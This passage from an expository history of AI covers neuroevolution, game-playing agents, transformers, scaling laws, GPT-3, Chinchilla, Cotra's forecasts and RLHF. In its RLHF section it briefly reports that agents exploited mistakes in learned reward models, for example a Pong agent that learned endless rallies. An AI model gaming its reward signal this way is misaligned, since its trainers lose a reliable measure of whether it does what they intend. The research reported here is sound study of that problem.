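In 2019 Google researchers applied the same approach to the transformer, a recent network design that was already good at translation. The search used 200 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, according to *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). The resulting Evolved Transformer scored 29.8 on a standard English-to-German test, measured in BLEU, which rates overlap with human translations. That was about half a point better than the 29.3 the 2021 paper reports for a network it describes as comparable to the standard transformer. Another network in the paper, nearly the same size as the Evolved Transformer, achieved most of that gain with much less computation, scoring 29.7 after three days of training on eight graphics processors.

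How much evolution contributed is also disputed. In Real and colleagues' experiments, evolution clearly beat random search over the same set of possible designs. But *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) points to a case in which random search beat the best evolved networks because people had chosen a better set of designs to search. The paper adds that the Evolved Transformer also came from a specially designed set, which combined attention with convolution.

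Clune saw architecture search as another case of learned designs replacing hand-made ones, and the ImageNet record supported his view. But a search that has to train thousands of networks becomes impractical when training one takes a large fraction of a laboratory's computers. Researchers can instead search among small networks and hope the best design also works at a larger size, as AmoebaNet-A's did. Even then, evolution improves the design of a network that gradient descent still trains, and other teams can copy that design without running their own search.

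### Agents that learned from games

Some researchers hoped to reach general AI by training agents in games. An agent is a system that chooses actions and sees their effects. Games provide unlimited practice and a clear score, and an agent that mastered enough of them might learn skills that also work outside games.

The first famous success was DQN, introduced by the London laboratory DeepMind in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that DQN learned to choose joystick moves directly from the pixels on the screen, without hand-designed features. Its network estimates the total future score for each possible action. Suppose it predicts 10 points for moving left, then moves left, gains 1 point, and predicts 12 points for the best next action. If the programmers count later points at 99% of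 their value, the first prediction should have been 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. Gradient descent moves the prediction towards that number. DQN also stores past moves and trains on random samples of them, which makes learning steadier.

DeepMind used the same program for every game but trained a separate network for each, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The method also failed on some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders and avoid enemies for a long time before scoring anything, so random exploration almost never earns a reward. Salimans and colleagues reported a score of 50 for DQN on this game and 0 for their own evolution strategies. On Private Eye, another game with rare rewards, an older neuroevolution method scored 10,747 and DQN scored 298.

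Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of DQN's success depended on deep learning. They identified some assumptions about images built into DQN's network structure and wrote a fixed set of simple features based on them. A linear model, which only adds up weighted features, performed competitively with DQN when it used these features. So a high Atari score didn't require a deep understanding of the game or skills useful outside it.

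In December 2016 OpenAI tried to solve the problem with variety by releasing Universe, a platform on which an agent saw a computer screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. Universe offered more than a thousand games and other tasks, and OpenAI hoped that an agent with such broad experience would learn new tasks quickly. No such agent emerged, and OpenAI later retired the platform. One difficulty was that the programs ran in real time. Salimans and colleagues trained on a billion frames per Atari game, which would take over six months to play at the normal speed of 60 frames a second. Running many copies at once saves time, but this is much harder with a thousand different programs than with one small simulator.

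DeepMind had more success with Go, a board game with simple rules and far too many positions to search exhaustively. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. One network picked out promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead.

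AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. It started with random play, used no human games, and combined AlphaGo's two networks into one. In each position, it used the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Training taught the network to predict the game's winner and the moves the search chose, which were usually better than the network's own. As the network improved, it guided the search better. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, notes that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then.

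This was a kind of self-improvement, but it improved only the network's play. People still wrote the training method, and nothing in Go could help the program write a better one. Two months later DeepMind used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but it trained a new network from scratch for each game. As with DQN, skill at one game didn't carry over to another.

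Several things probably kept these networks from generalizing beyond their own games. Training rewarded each network only for success at its own game, so it didn't favor features that would also help elsewhere. Training a finished network on a second game tends to overwrite what it learned from the first. Games also contain little information about anything else. People bring ideas from ordinary life to Go, such as attacking and defending, but AlphaGo Zero had no experience outside the game. Its method also depended on exact rules, complete information and a clear winner, which most human tasks lack.

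### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge in their 2008 debate. Players had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got better results by discarding it and simplifying the design. One laboratory had also pulled well ahead without buying components from a wide market. In about two years, Go programs went from having no serious chance against professionals to being far better than any of them. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast. Since the program did not redesign itself, he concluded that recursive self-improvement wasn't necessary for a sudden gain in ability.

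He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience. But people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He therefore doubted that needing real-world experience would slow an AI down much.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple, powerful tools exist. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. The debate, he said, was about whether one project could outperform the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Programmers usually handle varied tasks by combining many simple tools in complicated ways, and he argued that the details of such systems matter more than their basic architecture. He saw no reason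 to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need, or close to it.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about Go itself, where a compact method did make human expertise unnecessary. But Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules completely describe its world, so the program could replace accumulated knowledge with computation. A program can't discover a drug's side effects or the habits of a company's customers by playing against itself. DeepMind also held its lead only briefly. It published the method, and by May 2018 Facebook had released an open-source program based on it that beat professional players. This fits Hanson's expectation that ideas leak out, although DeepMind could have kept the method secret.

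Hanson thought the best evidence would come from how complicated the most broadly capable systems are. He considered the human brain one such system, and probably a complicated one. In 2017 no artificial system had anything like the brain's range, so there was none to compare it with.

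## 2017 to 2022: transformers and scaling laws

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, a few months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they wanted a network that trained faster than the recurrent networks that were then standard for translation.

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. It needs the updated list before it can process the next word, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. Information from the first word must also be preserved through 999 updates to affect the last. In a transformer, each layer processes all the words at once and connects every word directly to every other.

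### How a transformer works

A transformer starts by splitting text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. The English-to-German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has a list of 512 numbers, which training adjusts. The network adds a second list to this one, based on the token's position, because otherwise it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

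Each layer then multiplies a token's numbers by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what this token needs from the others, the key represents what it can offer, and the value is the information it passes on. These descriptions are only a guide, since nobody decides what the numbers mean. The layer combines the lists with this formula:

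Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of each key. Each entry of *QK*ᵀ is a score for one query and one key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. Softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take the sentence "The dog barked" and suppose that each key has four entries and each value is a single number. If the query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0), the calculation goes like this:

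| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| dog | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 10 |
| barked | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 5 |

Softmax raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each number in the fourth column, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72. It then divides each result by their total to get the weights. The output for "barked" is 0.09 × 0 + 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 5, or about 7.9. Most of this comes from "dog", so the network's representation of "barked" now includes information about what barked.

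Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the keys. Without it, "dog" would get 87% of the weight in this example. With much longer keys, one word could get nearly all the weight, and the slopes that gradient descent relies on would be close to zero.

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations in parallel in each layer so that each could pick up different relationships between words. A small ordinary network then processed each token separately, and these steps repeated for six layers.

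A transformer layer can process all the tokens in a passage at once. A graphics processor can therefore handle the whole passage with a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of work such chips do best. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, so 1,000 tokens need a million comparisons. The speed advantage applies mainly to training, because a transformer writing text has to produce each token before it can start on the next.

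The larger of the two transformers scored 28.4 BLEU in English-to-German translation after training for three and a half days on eight processors, about two points better than any earlier system. The smaller one trained for 12 hours and also beat all the earlier systems, including a combination of several networks that had used over twenty times as much computation.

### Predicting the next token

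The translation system learned from 4.5 million pairs of sentences, so it still depended on human translators. A network that predicts the next token can learn from any text. Given "The dog barked", it learns to predict "dog" from "The" and "barked" from "The dog", and the text supplies both answers.

Programmers set the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero, so that the network can't use the answer to make its prediction. The calculation for "dog" can then use "The" and "dog", but not "barked". This lets the network make predictions at every position in a passage at once. The network also gets the right answer after every token, which is far more information than Turing's rewards and punishments could provide.

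The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. The loss can't reach zero on real text, because even the best possible predictor often can't know which word a writer will choose.

### Scaling laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as networks grow. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as nothing else was in short supply, three simple formulas fitted the results:

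- Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076
- Loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / tokens)^0.095
- Loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / computation)^0.050, with computation in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP)

The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a fall of 5%. The gains were small but continued steadily over a very wide range of scales. The network's shape made surprisingly little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent.

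A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the computation. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on model size. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as many tokens.

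*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, since the exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for model size (0.076), which suggests that adding data helps more. But larger models learn more from each token and reach a given loss with less text, so a developer who makes the model larger doesn't need to add text at the same rate.

### GPT-3

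OpenAI put this advice into practice with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. The team repeated the sources it considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

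Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples before they could do a particular task well. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input. If a user types "cat: chat, bread: pain, water:", the most likely continuation is "eau". The model's parameters don't change, so it has to infer the task from the input. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning, and used "zero-shot" for inputs that contained only an instruction.

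| Test | Task | Best earlier system | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| StoryCloze | Choose the right ending for a story | 91.8% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible continuation | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

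GPT-3 scored lower than the earlier systems on three of these five tests, but most of those systems had been trained for the specific task. The earlier systems in the two question-answering rows could also look up documents, while GPT-3 could use only what it had learned in training. The ability to learn from examples seemed to depend on model size. On LAMBADA, adding examples lowered the score of OpenAI's smallest model by almost 20 percentage points and raised GPT-3's by about 10.

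LAMBADA had also been central to an argument about scaling. Critics had noticed that doubling the size of the best model raised its score by only 1.5 points, and concluded that much larger models were not the way forward. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous record holder, or a little over three doublings. At the critics' rate, it should have gained about 5 points. Without being given any examples, it gained 8, or about 2.4 points per doubling. The critics had relied on a single comparison and underestimated the gains from scaling.

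Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They later found that a significant minority of the LAMBADA test was in the training text, with a negligible effect on the score.

The loss stayed close to Kaplan's curve for another two orders of magnitude of computation. Apart from its scale, GPT-3 was very similar to its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, GPT-2. Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One compared the work to large particle-accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different specialities.

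### Gopher and Chinchilla

Kaplan's advice about how to spend a budget turned out to be wrong. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. They fitted a formula with three parts:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

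*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is loss that no predictor can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text.

DeepMind already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters to predict that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have only 40 to 70 billion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text.

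| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Six FLOP per parameter per token is an approximation, and DeepMind treated Gopher's and Chinchilla's training compute budgets as equal. Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text, so training a smaller model on more text was a better use of the compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Chinchilla also needed less compute to run, since the compute used to produce each token depends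 on the number of parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong partly because they used the same learning rate schedule for every run. The learning rate controls the size of each training step and normally shrinks towards the end of a run, so they judged shorter runs before the steps had finished shrinking. This made training on less data look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. Most of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

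Hoffmann's formula had problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results by reading the colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs. They found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts DeepMind's choice of 20. The corrected constants imply about 20. They still predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, 1.97 against 2.00, but the gap is about half as large as before.

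The new rule made the amount of training text much more important. By Hoffmann's estimates, GPT-3 should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion, and a model with a trillion parameters would need over 20 trillion.

### What a larger budget would buy

Scaling laws let a laboratory estimate the loss it could reach on a given budget before it built a model. It could measure how the loss fell in small models and extend the curve to a large one. By Kaplan's third formula, cutting the loss by 10% takes about eight times as much computation, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Hoffmann's formula suggests that halving it may be impossible, because the loss can't fall below 1.69.

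None of the older routes offered such an estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom could work out what computers an emulation would need at each level of detail, but they did not know which level would work or how useful a crude emulation would be. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether shortcuts would reduce the computation needed for evolutionary search by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Progress on seed AI was even harder to estimate, because researchers could learn almost nothing from a program too weak to improve itself about how much more work it needed.

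The estimates were only for the loss, however, and the useful abilities that investors wanted were much harder to predict. A group of 73 competitive forecasters in 2021 expected, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed both figures in March 2022. In late 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in his blog post *On being wrong about AI* that researchers still didn't understand deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

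### Copying the products of thought

One reason predicting text might lead towards general AI is that people have written down the results of a great deal of thinking. A network that learns to predict their writing can pick up facts, methods and arguments without researchers having to scan a brain or evolve one. Kaplan and colleagues began their paper with a version of this idea, that people can express and evaluate most reasoning tasks in language.

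Training GPT-3 took about a billion billion times less computation than Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate for repeating the evolution of nervous systems, which was 10³⁴ FLOP per second for a year, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Text also gives a network much broader experience than Go or Atari does, which probably explains why a single model could translate, answer trivia questions and finish stories. But language models still depend on evolution, because evolved brains produced the text they learn from.

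GPT-3 was trained on far more language than a child hears. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the average young American child hears around 6 million words a year. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens correspond to roughly 210 billion words, which a child would take about 35,000 years to hear. Evolution may have given children a better starting point for learning, and they also see, touch and experiment, which GPT-3 could not do. The network needed vast amounts of text to make up for what it lacked, so training on text avoids the need to build a brain only where people have written enough.

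A sceptic could also say that copying what people have written is different from learning to think. Arithmetic is a simple test of this, because the web can't contain every sum. Given a few examples, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, and OpenAI found fewer than 1% of the test problems in the training text, so it must have learned some method for adding. But the method was unreliable, and accuracy fell sharply with longer numbers, which someone who understood addition could handle by repeating the same steps.

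GPT-3 also partly supports both sides of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. The transformer is a compact, general design, as Yudkowsky expected, but GPT-3 learned almost everything from knowledge that many people had built up, as Hanson expected.

### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, had already made a historical argument for this kind of approach in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that 70 years of AI research showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers have about the same computing power throughout a single project, so they improve their results by building in human knowledge. Over a longer period they get far more computing power, and methods that can use it do better. Sutton gave the example of chess, where a program based on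 massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He recalled that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, because they had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game.

The lesson explains why hand-written rules lost, but not why gradient descent beat evolutionary search, which is also a general method that can use thousands of processors. Human design still mattered, because researchers invented convolution and attention, which made later computing power much more useful. Pretraining also depends on human knowledge, but gets it from text rather than from programmers.

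A few months after Kaplan's paper, the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who publishes as Gwern, went further in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020). Gwern proposed that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience on a very large scale. To explain why this might work, Gwern suggested that a small network with a small dataset can do well by memorising examples or using superficial patterns. When the problems are sufficiently varied and difficult, these tricks stop working, and training pushes the network towards more general methods.

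This is a conjecture about what happens inside networks, and smooth loss curves don't prove it. A network could keep reducing its loss by learning rarer and rarer facts. GPT-3's few-shot results are better evidence, because nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

### Objections to scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of the best-known critics. In August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, with examples of GPT-3 failing at everyday reasoning. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continues the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis argued that the model had learned how words go together but not how the world works, and that more data would make its text more fluent without fixing this. In a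 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus added that scaling laws are only observations and may stop holding, and that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them.

Supporters replied that a model's failures are weak evidence of what a larger model will do, since each new model fixed many of its predecessor's mistakes. The weakness of this reply is that it can excuse any failure. Marcus was also right that nothing guaranteed the curves would continue. In *scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern answered later critics by observing that "the curves have not bent", a reply based on evidence that could have turned out otherwise.

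*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had defended a similar view a year earlier. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus might manage small talk, but it couldn't give sensible advice to an islander who asked for help building a weapon from sticks to fight off a bear, because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

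A large text collection differs from the octopus's cable because it includes many descriptions of sticks, bears and how to make things. People can test whether a network can use those descriptions to solve a new problem. If general AI is defined by what a system can do, a correct solution is what counts, though Bender could answer that it still isn't understanding. Chalmers had defined intelligence by behaviour for the same reason. Aaronson recalled people telling him confidently that GPT-3 was just a stochastic parrot, no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned the user's statements into questions. That comparison is hard to defend, because ELIZA used hand-written patterns and could not learn a new task from examples.

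The 2021 paper's practical warnings did not depend on the dispute about meaning. It objected to the cost and energy use of large models, and to training them on text that nobody could properly inspect, because they would learn the prejudices of the people who wrote it. However, better prediction does not seem to make a model's writing more toxic. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but an automatic classifier gave their unprompted text average toxicity scores of 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that Hoffmann and colleagues considered negligible.

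The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would write text that sounded more like abstract reasoning but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That now looks much too pessimistic, although the later models that do well in mathematics competitions also had other kinds of training, so their success cannot be attributed to scaling on text alone.

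### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used these trends to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike general AI, transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022).

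Cotra assumed that deep learning would work if it had enough computation, and used biology to estimate how much was enough. Two of her yardsticks, or "anchors", are easy to calculate:

- A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the lifetime anchor.
- All the nervous systems in evolutionary history, at about 10²⁵ FLOP per second for a billion years, used roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is the evolution anchor.

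She gave these only 5% and 10% of the weight. Gopher and Chinchilla later came within a factor of two of the lifetime anchor without being close to general AI, so she was right not to rely on it. She gave most of the weight to estimates between the two extremes. For these, Cotra considered a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The total computation depends heavily on how long each example takes. A text predictor gets feedback after every token. If a system must work for an hour before its performance can be judged, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation as one that lasts a second.

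She then estimated how fast computation would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that people had been comparing computers with brains for decades and getting useless forecast dates, such as Moravec's. He argued that an engineer can learn little from a brain's energy use about how much energy a machine needs for the same job, and that the same is true of computation. Cotra partly allowed for this by using a very wide range, but her method still depended on biology giving roughly the right scale.

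Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the report again in March 2026. In the version read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he said Cotra had been right about scaling and had predicted the AI boom, but a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He was comparing one forecast with newer forecasts, so his verdict could still turn out to be wrong.

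Alexander mainly blamed Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. The one study available in 2020 had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving every two to three years for transformative AI. Over ten years, halving every three years reduces the requirement about tenfold, while halving every 16 months reduces it about 180-fold. Alexander thought even the study's estimate of progress was far too low.

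A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had also influenced this number, and that Cotra would have adjusted another one if it had produced a date that sounded absurd. Alexander replied that she had used the only study available and had openly rounded its result down, but the commenter was not convinced. When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, she listed about five changes that shortened it, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. The commenter took this as evidence that the model could always have produced an earlier date.

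## 2017 to 2023: human feedback turns text predictors into assistants

A pretrained model such as GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might just write more phrases of the same kind, according to Fortune (2022). That is a reasonable prediction, because the request could easily come from a list of exercises on a web page. Users could often get an answer by rewording the prompt or adding examples, but this took skill. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), called predicting the next word "very different" from doing the task a user wants.

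OpenAI needed another training signal, but no programmer could write a formula that scores an answer's helpfulness the way an Atari game counts points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the score from people's choices.

### How the method works

For language models, RLHF usually has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict these answers token by token, just as in pretraining.
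2. **Reward model.** The model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second stage exists because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people have time to make. After training on some thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score any number of new answers.

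People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give consistent marks. To turn their choices into scores, the reward model uses the softmax formula from the transformer, applied to two numbers:

Chance that people prefer A to B = *e*^(score of A) / (*e*^(score of A) + *e*^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same result. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln(0.27), or 1.31, and gradient descent raises B's score relative to A's.

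In the third stage, the model could learn to write strange answers that happen to score well, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, meaning the model as it stood after the imitation stage. Training maximises the average of:

Reward = score − *β* × ln(tuned model's probability of the answer / original model's probability of it)

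Suppose *β* is 0.1. An ordinary answer scores 2, and the tuned model is 20 times as likely to write it as the original. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7. A bizarre answer scores 3, but the tuned model is 500 million times as likely to write it as the original. The logarithm is about 20, so the penalty is 2 and the reward is 1. The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same answer every time.

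### From backflips to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind first tried the approach on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They were partly motivated by the worry, found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and elsewhere, that an AI's objective might not match what people value. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The agent started from random behaviour and never saw the game's score. The reward model kept learning from new clips as the agent improved.

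In the best-known result, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. They gave the feedback themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward formula for a good backflip, but the researchers could recognise one.

On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train an agent that nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than A3C trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking and so supplied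 the subgoals that Minsky had recommended for the credit assignment problem.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout it, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to human preferences in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and was superhuman in two, but agents again exploited mistakes in the reward model.

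*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. An earlier project had produced summaries that its hired labelers liked but its researchers thought were poor, so this time the team trained the labelers closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. On a sample of these, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

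Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the difference, but labelers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time after a correction for length. That version also summarized news articles well, although it was trained only on Reddit posts.

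This result doesn't show that giving feedback is a better use of people's time than writing examples for a model to imitate. Collecting the labelers' judgments took thousands of hours, so Stiennon and colleagues could not also have them spend as much effort writing excellent summaries.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might ask. They applied all three stages to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The first stage used about 13,000 prompts, the second 33,000 and the third 31,000, most of them from OpenAI's customers. In the second stage, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward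 model could learn much more from one ranking than from a single comparison.

Labelers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The table shows how often they preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
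|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt containing examples of following instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 after the imitation stage only | 73% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks written as instructions | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The margins of error are two to four points, so the second and third rows are too close to tell apart. Two of the researchers competed to find a good prompt, spending an hour each. FLAN and T0 consist largely of tasks a computer can mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

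InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) when the answer should have come only from a supplied text. But questions with false premises could still easily mislead it. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it added that there was no hard evidence for this. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises, and that the model had learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility.

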